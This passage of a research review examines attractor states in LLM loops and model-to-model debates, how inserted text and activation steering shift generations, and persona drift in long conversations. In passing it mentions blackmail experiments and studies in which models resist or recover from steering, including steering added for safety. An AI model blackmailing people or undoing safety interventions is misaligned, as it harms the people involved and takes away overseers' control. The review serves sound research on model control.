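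The cycles continued when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between four models. Changing 5% of the text after every round had a modest effect. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping the positions of words lowered it to 0.62. A higher temperature made successive versions less alike, but the alternation continued until the text turned into nonsense.

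In each round the model wrote ten candidates and the researchers kept the most probable one, which favoured convergence. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle, so the reported scores probably overstate how regular paraphrases would be under ordinary sampling.

These cycles also have much narrower basins than the word "attractor" may suggest. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a sentence about the filibuster and one about cooking can't end in the same cycle. A basin can at most contain different wordings of one text. Each run started from a single version written by a person, so the evidence for such a basin is that the alternation resumes after small edits.

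### Conversations between copies of one model

Conversations are less constrained, because each reply can introduce new content. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, with one copy arguing for a proposal and the other against. Most debates ran for 20 turns. They used a separate model to turn each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for each topic so that the topic would not dominate the comparison.

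The debates started close together and then moved apart according to which model was speaking. The same broad pattern appeared when both copies had a neutral role. Some debates were repeated with three random seeds and ended in similar regions each time. These results suggest that where a debate ends depends on the model, and not just on the assigned roles or chance in a single run.

Ko and Geiping also calculated a separation score. It takes the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divides it by the spread of the model's own final replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and the researchers read any value above one as separation. That threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two clouds of points is the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each cloud, so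 the score equals

1 + (spread of the other model + squared distance between centres) / own spread.

The score cannot fall below 1, and two clouds of points with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Their endpoints may still be distinct, but the better evidence for this is that the debates moved apart over time and did so again with new seeds.

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints they had each reached when debating a copy of themselves. The gap shrank by 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano but did not shrink for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some of the reduction would occur even if neither model affected the other's style, because two models in the same debate respond to the same arguments, whereas the original endpoints came from separate debates.

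Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved toward its partner, by locating where it ended up on a line from its own endpoint (0) to its partner's (1). Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. They conclude that Haiku resists influence and attracts other models, while GPT-4.1 nano is easy to move.

But random variation alone can produce values of this size. Three unrelated points scattered in a space with hundreds of dimensions form a nearly equilateral triangle. Suppose the corners are a model's own endpoint, its partner's endpoint and the endpoint of their joint debate. The model then seems to have moved 0.5 of the way towards its partner and 0.87 sideways. Ko and Geiping report average sideways movements between 0.73 and 0.89. A model whose replies vary more between runs will also seem easier to pull, so part of the difference between Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano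 may come from how consistent each model is.

Their analysis of conversational traits is stronger evidence of influence. Another model rated every turn on a scale from 0 to 1. Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Haiku's partners also made more such comments than they did when talking to copies of themselves. Opinions followed no common pattern. Several models became more neutral in both roles, a GPT model assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it, and Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

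The best-known example of conversations ending the same way comes from the system card, or report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude, and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

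One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other just did. If every reply were 10% warmer than the one before, 20 replies would make the conversation almost seven times as warm. This kind of amplification evidently doesn't happen in every conversation. In the neutral discussions that Ko and Geiping studied, the models' opinions settled at levels specific to each model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. A rate of 90% is good evidence that many conversations end in the same state, but not that they would stay there after a new message.

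### Pushing a settled loop

Kaplanski tested how large a perturbation it takes to move a settled generation. In his main experiment, GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, and the program appended each continuation, about 600 characters long, to the transcript. At step 15 he replaced the model's continuation with another passage. He then checked whether the run ended in the same cluster as an unperturbed run of the same prompt. The clusters were based on the last 4,000 characters of the transcript, which cover six or seven steps.

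By the middle of a run, these loops were fairly settled. In a separate set of 40-step runs, a simple classifier predicted the cluster of the last 12 steps from the state at step 10 with 73% accuracy, even for types of prompt absent from its training data.

Kaplanski inserted passages taken from other runs of the same loop. The perturbed run then ended in a different cluster in 41.5% of cases with 20 inserted tokens, 51% with 50 and 67% with 400, where the curve had nearly levelled off. Randomness alone accounts for about 35%, so the largest effect was 32 percentage points. Kaplanski estimates that about 40 tokens are enough to make half of the pairs differ, but his data include only five families of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 242 tokens.

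The kind of text mattered as well as the amount. In a smaller experiment with 50 runs per condition, passages from other runs led to a different final cluster in 54% of cases. Coherent text on an unrelated subject did so in 24%, and meaningless placeholder text in 18%. A passage from a similar run is easy to continue, so the model tends to follow it. In the blackmail experiments, inserted sentences also had more influence when they resembled what the model would have written.

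### Moves that last

Kaplanski also counted lasting escapes, where a run changes cluster immediately after the insertion and is outside its original cluster at the end. A different final cluster alone does not show that the inserted text moved the run and kept it there. He compared a program that kept only the most recent 12,000 characters with one that kept the full history.

With clipping, Kaplanski reports a lasting escape rate of about 36% for 400 inserted tokens, but his own counts give 28%. Of 200 runs, 69 changed cluster at once and 13 of these later returned, leaving 56. With the full history, the rate was 53% at 400 tokens and 79% at 1,500, and it stayed between 74% and 78% for longer insertions.

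Kaplanski's explanation is that clipping removes the inserted text from the context after 10 to 15 steps, and the run then drifts back to where it would have gone anyway. The attention-window experiment makes this plausible, since tiny perturbations that left the window in time had no effect there. But the results for 400 tokens don't fit the explanation well. Only 34.5% of the clipped runs changed cluster immediately, compared with 68% of the runs with full history, although the transcript was still too short at that point for clipping to make a difference. Of the runs that moved, 81% with clipping and 78% without it were still outside their original cluster at the end.

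The two conditions therefore differed in how many runs changed cluster immediately after the insertion, but hardly at all in how often displaced runs came back. The clustering method may explain the first difference. When Kaplanski grouped the clipped runs with another method, 68.5% of them changed cluster immediately, twice as many as with the first method and almost exactly the same share as with full history.

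The results for 1,500 tokens are also hard to interpret because an insertion of that length, about 6,000 characters, fills the whole 4,000-character window that determines the cluster. Nearly every run therefore appears to move at once, whatever the model does next. By the last step, the window contains only text that the model wrote after the insertion, so a run that is still in a different cluster shows a change in the model's own writing. But some unperturbed runs would also have changed cluster between steps 14 and 29, and the 79% includes such cases. Kaplanski did not test insertions this long with clipping, so the gap between 36% and 79% combines the effects of memory and longer insertions.

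Kaplanski continued the full-history runs for another 50 steps and found clearer evidence that a large perturbation can have a lasting effect. After 30 steps, 51% of the runs with a 1,500-token insertion were in the cluster they had first moved to, and the share was 53% after 80 steps, with no sign of a gradual return.

Runs also escaped more often when the inserted text was varied. With insertions of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens made up of different passages, 74% to 79% of runs escaped, compared with 54% to 58% when Kaplanski repeated a single passage to reach the same length. He suggests that the model recovers more easily from a repeated signal. Token count may also be a poor measure of dose, because further copies of a passage add little to the first.

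### Appending and replacing

The loops described so far use an append update, which adds each output to the earlier text. In a replace update, the latest output becomes the entire input for the next step, as when a model paraphrases its own last paraphrase. Some agents do something similar when they replace a long history with a summary.

Each step in a replace loop receives only the previous step's output. When the experiment replaced that output with inserted text, it deleted the old run and started a new one. This is why inserted text changed the final cluster in more than 90% of runs, even when it was meaningless, and why replace loops at first seemed extremely fragile.

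Kaplanski separated the two effects with a second kind of insertion. He showed the model the inserted text for one step but passed on only the model's own output. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a different cluster from the unperturbed run, with 50 runs per condition. "Kept" means the inserted text replaced the model's output, and "shown once" means it disappeared after one step.

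| Loop | 80 tokens, kept | 80 tokens, shown once | 200 tokens, kept | 200 tokens, shown once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append: continue the text | 54 | 40 | 70 | 36 |
| Replace: paraphrase | 92 | 32 | 98 | 18 |
| Replace: summarise, then negate | 90 | 18 | 92 | 12 |

In the replace loops, where each output overwrites the previous state, most of the apparent fragility disappeared when the old state was kept. A model that reads a misleading passage once and then carries forward only its own paraphrase usually continues much as before. But if an agent copies the same passage into the summary that replaces its memory, it loses any earlier information that would have contradicted the passage.

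The append loop gives better evidence for the role of retained history than the comparison with clipping. When 200 tokens were inserted, 70% of runs ended elsewhere if the text stayed in the transcript, and 36% did if it was removed after one step. Both conditions come from the same experiment and use the same dose, so a separate set of clusters or a longer insertion can't explain the difference. The 36% is close to the 35% for unperturbed pairs in the main experiment.

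In another version, the model simulated a conversation between a curious user and a helpful assistant. Inserting 20 tokens of unrelated text led to a different final cluster in 70% of runs, but inserting 400 tokens did so in only 58%. This could mean that conversations are easy to move, or that unperturbed conversations differ about that often and the inserted text had little effect.

The timing of the insertion mattered in these conversations. The rate was 78% for an insertion at step 15 and 52% for one at step 25. Kaplanski interprets the drop as a basin that hardens over time, but an insertion at step 25 leaves only four steps for two runs to diverge. In the append loop, timing made no clear difference.

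### Sensitive inside, stable as a whole

Nearby runs can separate quickly without leaving a basin, as the two simulations of the atmosphere did. A simple example shows when a push does move a run out. It starts with a number such as 3.14. Each step keeps the whole part and doubles the fraction, dropping any whole number that results, so the fraction goes from 0.14 to 0.28, then to 0.56 and then to 0.12. The fractions are chaotic, because a difference of one millionth between two of them doubles at each step and becomes about as large as it can be after 20 steps. The steps never change the whole part, so only a push that changes it moves the number to another basin.

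A push can still change the whole part if it is large enough or comes at the right moment. Adding 0.01 to the number changes the whole part only when the fraction is at least 0.99, which happens about 1% of the time. Adding 0.3 changes it about 30% of the time. The share of runs that cross from 3 to 4 therefore rises gradually with the size of the push, even though the boundary is sharp, because the fraction at the time of the push is unpredictable. So the gradual rise in Kaplanski's results is compatible with sharp boundaries between basins.

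In a text, the exact wording behaves somewhat like the fraction and the style or subject like the whole part. In the paraphrase experiments, the wording varied more at a higher temperature, but the texts continued to alternate between two versions. Unlike in the number example, random sampling gives the text a small push at every token. A generation may therefore eventually leave even a basin that withstands nearly every push, as with the repetition loops.

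How stable a generation seems also depends on how finely the researcher divides the possible endings. Kaplanski's main analysis used 12 clusters, but for the append loop the alternative method found only one or two large regions, so many of the changes he counted may be movements within one basin. With 400 inserted tokens and clipping, the share of runs that moved immediately and stayed in their new cluster was 10% with four clusters, 16% with 12, and 39.5% with the alternative method.

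It is also unclear what a change of cluster means for behaviour. Kaplanski had another model describe the append loop's clusters from samples of their text. They differed mainly in register, with sentimental stories in one, technical tutorials in another and policy discussions in a third. A run that writes a tutorial might therefore stay in the same cluster if its advice becomes dangerous but its tone doesn't change. Studying safety-related behaviour would require repeating the experiment with outcomes such as refusals, tool calls or test results in place of the clusters, which Kaplanski's method allows.

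Another limitation is that Farid's exact results come from models with at most a billion parameters. Within that range, larger models had deeper loops, and the median gap at which the loops settled rose from 3.0 in a model with 70 million parameters to 4.8 in one with a billion. That trend may not hold for models that are hundreds of times larger and trained very differently. Kaplanski repeated part of his work with GPT-4.1 nano and found the same general types of loop, but he did not reproduce the dose measurements. Ko and Geiping studied more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1, but they did not test whether conversations between copies would return to their endpoints after being pushed away.

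## How long the effect of activation steering lasts

Inserted text is one way to push a generation off course. Activation steering pushes on the model's internal state instead, by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. If h is the vector for one token after a certain layer, the software replaces it with

h + αv,

where v is the direction, usually scaled to length one, and α is the strength. The later layers then compute with the altered vector. If v is perpendicular to h and α equals the length of h, the new vector is 41% longer than the old one and points 45 degrees away from it.

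The usual way to find v is to compare two sets of examples. For a politeness direction, a researcher runs the model on polite and impolite sentences, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and takes the difference:

v = (μ(polite) − μ(impolite)) / ‖μ(polite) − μ(impolite)‖.

Anything else that differs between the two groups also ends up in v. If most of the polite sentences are about hotels, steering towards politeness also steers towards hotels. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created such a bias on purpose by drawing about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. A direction based on plain averages then pointed mostly towards those topics, and its steering score fell by 46%.

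"Steering decay" can mean that the effect ends when the intervention ends, that it weakens while the software is still adding the vector, or that the model returns to its original course despite the vector. We can learn little about one of these from evidence about another.

### After the steering stops

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. They used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, ending a maths solution with a boxed answer, and ending one with a plain-text answer. These short interventions often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and they usually reduced the model's accuracy less.

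A refusal lasts because an answer that begins with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal. In one example, the steered model responded to a request for instructions to make a synthetic opioid by starting with "Sorry", and it kept refusing without further steering.

The format of a final answer is harder to explain this way, because the model first has to solve the problem, which could take up to 4,096 tokens. Steering at the start still influenced the last line. It even controlled the plain-text format better than a written instruction did, perhaps because these models usually put mathematical answers in a box and the instruction had to override that default.

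A short intervention is not necessarily a small one. For each duration, Zhu and Zhu chose the strength that gave the most control while preserving at least 80% of the model's normal accuracy, and the strongest option was ten times the average length of an activation. They also worked out how much stronger a push on one token must be to replace weaker pushes on many. If every token in a set S receives strength λ, the matching strength for a single token j is

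β = λ · (attention paid to all tokens in S) / (attention paid to token j).

Suppose 128 steered tokens together receive 60% of a later token's attention and the last prompt token receives 3%. A push on that one token must be 20 times as strong to have the same effect. The rule is an approximation that treats the attention weights as fixed, but it correctly predicted which of the strengths tested in a 7-billion-parameter model would match best. It also implies that the direct influence of a single steered token should shrink as the answer grows and attention spreads over more text.

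Zhu and Zhu did not test whether cached states or text carried the effect that far, but other experiments show that cached states can at least start such an effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave models a malicious system prompt and steered them back towards honesty or compassion. The honesty score of Qwen3.6-27B peaked at about 80 when the steering covered both the prompt and the answer, and at about 50 when it covered only the answer. For compassion, the peaks were about 80 and 65. The prompt was the same in both conditions, so the additional effect must have begun in the states the model computed from it.

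In another example, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* edits the cache once to encourage step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy under greedy decoding rose in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by less than three percentage points. But the edited cache already affects the first words of the answer, so the text itself may have carried the effect from there. Neither experiment shows that altered cached states still matter hundreds of tokens later.

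### While the steering continues

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model away from rechecking its own work, adding the steering vector only at paragraph breaks and scaling it to the same length as the activation. On a standard set of 1,319 school-level maths problems, this shortened answers by 46% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

To see whether the effect faded, Vitenko counted the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait" or "Let me verify", at different positions in the answer. The test used 120 problems and a limit of 6,144 tokens. Without steering, 42% of paragraphs 6 to 10 and 47% of paragraphs 31 to 50 opened with doubt. With steering, the shares were 0.4% and 0%. With a random vector of the same length added at the same places, they were 40% and 43%.

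The steering also worked when it started late. In a separate test on 200 problems, it saved 49% of tokens when it began at the first paragraph break and 44% when it began after 1,024 tokens, so there was no sign that the model became harder to steer as its answer grew. But the method steered the model again at every paragraph break, and the results would look the same if each effect wore off within a sentence.

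Vitenko therefore also measured how much the earlier pushes affected later tokens through the cache. Vitenko ran 789 answers that the steered model had written, 1.93 million tokens in total, through the model twice, once with the vector added at the same places as before and once without it. In both runs the model read the recorded tokens instead of choosing new ones, and Vitenko compared the probabilities it gave each token.

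This separates the two routes because the text is identical in both runs. Any difference in the probability of a token far from the steered positions must therefore have come through the cached states. There was almost no such difference. The median ratio of the two probabilities was 793 for tokens directly after a steered break and 1.00 for all other tokens, with 99.1% of the ratios for those other tokens between 0.8 and 1.2.

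The last ratio, 793, is surprisingly large. It means that the unsteered model would have chosen the recorded token at most about once in 800 times. The unsteered model starts more than half of its paragraphs without expressing doubt, so removing doubt alone should only about double the probability of an ordinary opening. The vector evidently did more than suppress doubt. On competition problems at the same strength, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers.

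The small ratios elsewhere are good evidence that the cached pushes had little influence on most tokens, but some changes can occur without producing a large ratio. If a token has a probability of 0.98 with steering and 0.90 without, the ratio is 1.09, well within the narrow band, but the chance of some other token is 2% with steering and 10% without. The 0.9% of ratios outside the band also amount to about 22 tokens per answer, which could include a forking token.

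The comparison has a more serious limitation. Whether the model expresses doubt is determined directly after a paragraph break, and all those positions were steered. The comparison therefore can't show whether steering at earlier breaks would have suppressed doubt at an unsteered one. Vitenko could test this by steering only the first ten breaks and counting expressions of doubt at the eleventh.

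The result also may not apply to ordinary steering, which changes every token. Vitenko steered 3 to 5% of tokens in most tests, and only about 1% in the comparison of probabilities. A crude linear model shows why this matters. Suppose that a fraction f of tokens receive the vector v directly, and that every token also picks up a fraction g of the average push in the tokens before it. In the long run, the average push m satisfies

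m = f · v + g · m, so m = f · v / (1 − g).

With g = 0.5, steering every token produces an average push of 2v, twice the intended amount, while steering 3% of tokens produces only 0.06v. Real networks are not linear, and normalization limits such growth, but altering one cached state in a hundred is still a mild test of whether repeated pushes accumulate.

### Twenty replies with every token steered

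In a harder test, Xenos and colleagues steered every token that Qwen3-8B generated in 20-reply conversations and kept the altered states in the cache. Each steering direction represented one of five concepts that the replies were supposed to express. Another model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table shows the percentage of replies that met both criteria.

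| Method | First reply | 20th reply |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 36 | 10 |
| Linear-AcT, which transforms activations in several layers | 52 | 37 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 93 | 80 |
| Instruction in the system prompt, no steering | 91 | 71 |

Contrastive Covariance Steering, the researchers' own method, removes from the steering direction any component that also varies strongly among examples of other concepts, such as topic or style.

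All four methods did worse by the end, but with the new method the quality of the writing declined while the effect of steering did not weaken. The share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, but the share that expressed it in poor text rose from 2% to 18%. Only 80% of the last replies expressed the concept fluently.

Steering with the simple difference of averages failed because the model fell into repetition loops. The cleaner direction may have held up better because a direction that also contains an incidental topic or style pushes the model towards that too at every token. Xenos and colleagues also chose all strengths by their results on the first reply, so a strength that suited one reply may have been too high for 20 replies. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only five concepts, but the contrast with Vitenko's results is what we would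 expect if pushes accumulate when applied at every token.

### Removing the vector at a later layer

Steering might last longer if it changed something the model keeps using, such as an internal record of its current task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) looks for such a change within the computation of a single token.

Each layer adds its output to its input, so a vector added at layer 8 is still present at layer 20, along with whatever the layers in between have computed in response to it. Shih and colleagues added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving only the intervening layers' response to it. If the early layers had turned the vector into a lasting internal state, its effect on the answer should have survived the subtraction.

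Researchers tested whether the effect of a steering vector lasts after they subtract the vector at a later layer. In all 14 cases, which covered two models and simple word tasks such as translating from English to Spanish, the effect lasted only if they subtracted the vector late in the network. Much of the effect remained only from about layer 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from layer 18 or later of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. For most of the network, then, the answer depended on the vector still being there. The test measured short answers, so it does not directly show what would happen over a long text.

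The vectors were also far larger than the changes that occur naturally. Shih and colleagues compared prompts whose examples demonstrated the task with prompts in which they had shuffled the example answers. The effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Successful steering of this kind seems to override the computation at the moment it acts, without recreating the state the model would reach by itself.

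A different edit in the same study had a lasting effect. Shih and colleagues trained a model to write down a puzzle's state after every move. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped the model's internal record of this bit but left the written token unchanged. In two versions of the puzzle, the next state the model wrote followed from the flipped value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of similar complexity.

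When the model wrote all the states itself, about 86% of the edited runs in one version were still following the altered course at each of the next three states. In the other version, the effect persisted less reliably. The effect probably persists partly because, once the model has written a state that follows from the flipped value, the error is in the text, and correct moves from there lead to more wrong states.

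### When a steered model returns to the topic

A model sometimes stops following a steering vector while the vector is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and steered every generated token towards something unrelated. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, some corresponding to recognisable topics.

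In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation. The steering still had some effect, since the new explanation contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of the steered answers its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of their steered answers. The difference may be due to size, but the models also differed in design and training. None of the 7,892 answers without steering included a restart.

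The rates also depend on how strong the steering is. The researchers adjusted the strength for each direction so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. Weaker steering leaves little to correct, and stronger steering makes the text incoherent.

These figures count only restarts that the model announces, so the real rate of recovery may be higher than 3.8%. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a broader measure that included gradual returns to the topic, but they didn't use it for their results because the judging model scored such answers much higher than people did.

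A model can announce a restart even when nothing is interfering with its activations, so a restart is not by itself evidence that the model detects interference. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered ones.

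The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, as an inserted mistake can in a chain of reasoning. The model restarted less often and less successfully when it was steered, so it seems to react to what it has written and not necessarily to the steering vector.

This experiment also shows how the text alone can prolong the effect after steering stops, because the unsteered model recomputed all its cached states from the words. In at least 86% of cases, it produced no explicit restart, even though steering was no longer pushing it off topic. Some of these answers may still have returned to the topic. The openings also came from answers in which the steered model had later restarted, so they may have been easier to correct than most.

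After a restart, the steering vector still pushes the model off topic. McKenzie and colleagues examined 447 restarts and scored the relevance of the text in three conditions, all with steering. The average score was 8.7 points without any opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matching length, and 54.5 for the text that had actually followed the restarts. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery, and that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism.

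Part of the rest may be a selection effect. The 447 episodes were in the sample because the model had restarted and, under the study's definition, the restart had improved the answer. The continuations in the other two conditions were new attempts that could fail. A fairer comparison would also generate new continuations from the first words of each correction.

There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching them off reduced the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce successful recovery. But the 26 features are a mixed group, and about half were more active in on-topic text.

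A simple instruction had a much larger effect. When prompted to stop and get back on track if it noticed a digression, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share that succeeded stayed the same.

The same tendency could protect a model against hostile steering or undo steering that someone added for safety. McKenzie and colleagues did not test directions related to safety. They steered models towards topics unrelated to the user's question, which made correction easier because the mismatch was obvious. The effects of steering towards flattery or overconfidence would often be less obvious.

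### Starting strong and tapering off

If an early push is often enough and constant pushing damages the text, an obvious compromise is to start strongly and then reduce the strength. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, did this with two small Gemma-2 models, steering them towards step-by-step reasoning on maths problems. The strength at token t, counted from zero, was

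α(t) = α / (1 + ωt)^k.

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second and 50 at the third. From the 14th token on, it is below 1. The strengths add up to at most about 647 over an answer of any length, which is 1.6 times the first one. In total strength, this schedule is therefore very close to steering only one or two tokens.

Constant steering at high strength made the smaller model repeat "Since Since Since". A lower constant strength preserved some accuracy but still did worse than tapering. Accuracy was also lower with a slower taper (k = 1). With that taper, the strengths over 200 tokens add up to about ten times the initial strength, and the total keeps growing with more tokens.

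With the fast taper, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 49% of school-level maths problems, compared with 22% without steering. But adding the single word "to" to the prompt, with no steering, also produced 49%. Steering with a direction based on averages consistently made the model begin its answer with "First", and accuracy was 53%, compared with 54% when Xie supplied that word directly. Eight worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 70%.

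These comparisons suggest that in this task most of the effect comes through the written text. The steering makes the model choose a helpful first word, and the rest of the solution follows from that word. However, equal accuracy does not prove that the solutions were the same, and Xie ran each condition only once.

Zhu and Zhu compared several schedules on one 7-billion-parameter model. One reduced the steering strength exponentially, to 37% of its initial value after 128 tokens. Its total dose over a long answer equals about 128 tokens at full strength, so it is much closer to continuous steering than Xie's schedule is. They also tested a linear decline and two rules that adjust the strength as the text develops. One of these rules measures how much steering would change the next-token probabilities and steers more strongly when that change is large. Zhu and Zhu note that earlier work found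 that this rule steered mostly near the start, which makes sense if the text soon supports the desired behaviour by itself.

On some tasks, several of these schedules gave more control than steering that stopped after one or five tokens, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. Steering for five tokens generally gave more control than steering for one, but reduced accuracy somewhat more. The answers in these tests were at most 4,096 tokens long, and each task needed only one kind of behaviour throughout. Tapering the strength could have a larger advantage in a long conversation, where the text may stop supporting the behaviour. Xenos and colleagues suggest reducing the strength beyond 20 turns, but did not test this.

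## Persona drift in long conversations

Researchers use the term persona drift for a model's shift away from the character or manner it was trained or told to have. For example, a chatbot told to reply in French may switch to English, or an assistant that at first said it had no preferences may start to express some. This can happen in long conversations, where much of the text the model reads comes from someone else and the original instruction is further back with every turn.

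Persona drift has several possible explanations. A small early lapse may grow because the model reads its own out-of-character reply and continues in the same vein. If so, erasing that reply should prevent the drift. The persona instruction may instead lose influence as text accumulates after it, whatever the text is about, in which case repeating the instruction should help. Or the model may be responding to the conversation's current content, and would have responded the same way if that content had come at the start. Changing the subject should then be enough to stop the drift.

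### The fading instruction

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. The researchers went back to every round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the answer with a short program. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, with prompts drawn from a set of 100, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instruction less and less over the eight rounds.

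The chatbot also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen. The fading of a chatbot's own instruction can explain why it stops speaking French, but not why it becomes more cheerful when its partner has been told to be joyful. It must have picked up the cheerfulness from the partner's messages.

To see why the instruction might fade, Li and colleagues added up the attention weights that each new token gave to the system prompt. If attention were spread evenly over the context, a prompt of P tokens would receive the share

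P/(P + t)

after t further tokens. With P = 100, the share would be 25% when the context holds 400 tokens and 12.5% when it holds 800, so it would halve during a single 400-token reply. The measurements looked different. The share hardly changed within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, which suggests that the partner's messages mattered more than length alone. The researchers propose that a model's own words stay within a narrow range of internal directions, while a partner's words can bring in new ones.

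This is weak evidence about the cause of the drift. The published curves show one attention head in a model with 7 billion parameters, over 12 conversations, while the drift appeared in a model ten times as large. Li and colleagues write that they observed only that drift and attention decay occur together, and they treat the causal link as a hypothesis.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the idea more directly by putting the same human-written text after two prompts that differed in a word, in phrasing or in language, and comparing the model's hidden states along that text. As in Vitenko's comparison, any difference had to come through the cached states. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt in tokens and α was between 0.55 and 0.7 in all but the first layers. With α = 0.6,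 the difference falls by about a third each time the distance doubles, so at the 1,024th token it is about 8% of its size at the 16th.

The prompt's influence also faded in untrained networks with the same architecture, though more slowly, so the fading does not simply reflect how topics change in human writing. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution, the fading stopped or even reversed, at least in models early in their training. This supports the causal link Li and colleagues suspected. But Xiang also found that attention weights measure influence poorly, because models often direct a lot of attention to the first token, which carries little information about the prompt's content.

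Xiang measured internal traces of a prompt, not whether a model follows it, and the text after the prompt was unrelated to it. In a real conversation, a model told to answer in French may have five French answers in its context, which support the instruction even after its direct influence has faded. One English answer removes some of that support, so a fading instruction could make a lapse more likely, and that lapse could make further lapses more likely. Li and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these two effects. One way to separate them would be to replace the lapsed replies with ones that follow the instruction and check whether the model still drifts at the same rate.

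A model may also confuse its own role with the other speaker's. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a client with a detailed persona and another respond as an adviser. They kept the words and their order the same and changed only how the conversation history labelled the speakers. The client model received either a standard transcript with role labels or one that marked each message as its own or its partner's. With the second format, the client's persona drifted less in all three models tested, and human raters no longer found "echoing", where one speaker takes on the other's language and views.

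Neither the distance from the instruction nor the content of the messages can explain that improvement at the start of a conversation, since both were the same. Luo and Laban measured drift by asking the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations and comparing the answers with those it gave before the conversation. Some change is appropriate, because a client who has received good advice should be less worried. This affects the amount of drift they report more than it affects the comparison between the two kinds of label.

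Recent models still drift from assigned personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models played a student with ADHD. Four judging models rated the student's symptoms after every four turns. Repeating the persona reduced the drift but did not end it. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models can describe their persona correctly when asked, even though their spontaneous behaviour has changed. Direct test questions may therefore underestimate drift.

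### Drift along the Assistant Axis

A model can drift even when it has no written instructions to drift from. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift in conversations with no system prompt. They looked inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and tracked the helpful assistant character that the models had acquired in training.

They first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The model answered 240 questions under five different prompts for each role, which makes 1,200 answers per role. A judging model selected the answers that were fully in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of those answers to get one vector per role. They did the same for ordinary answers without a role. The Assistant Axis is the difference

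v = μ(assistant) − average of μ(role) over all roles.

A reply's position is the projection of its average activations onto v. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its ordinary assistant state, and a low value means it resembles its state during role-play. As with the steering directions described earlier, v may also capture other differences between the two sets of answers. But when Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant end, the models were more willing to adopt other identities, so the direction does influence the character a model presents.

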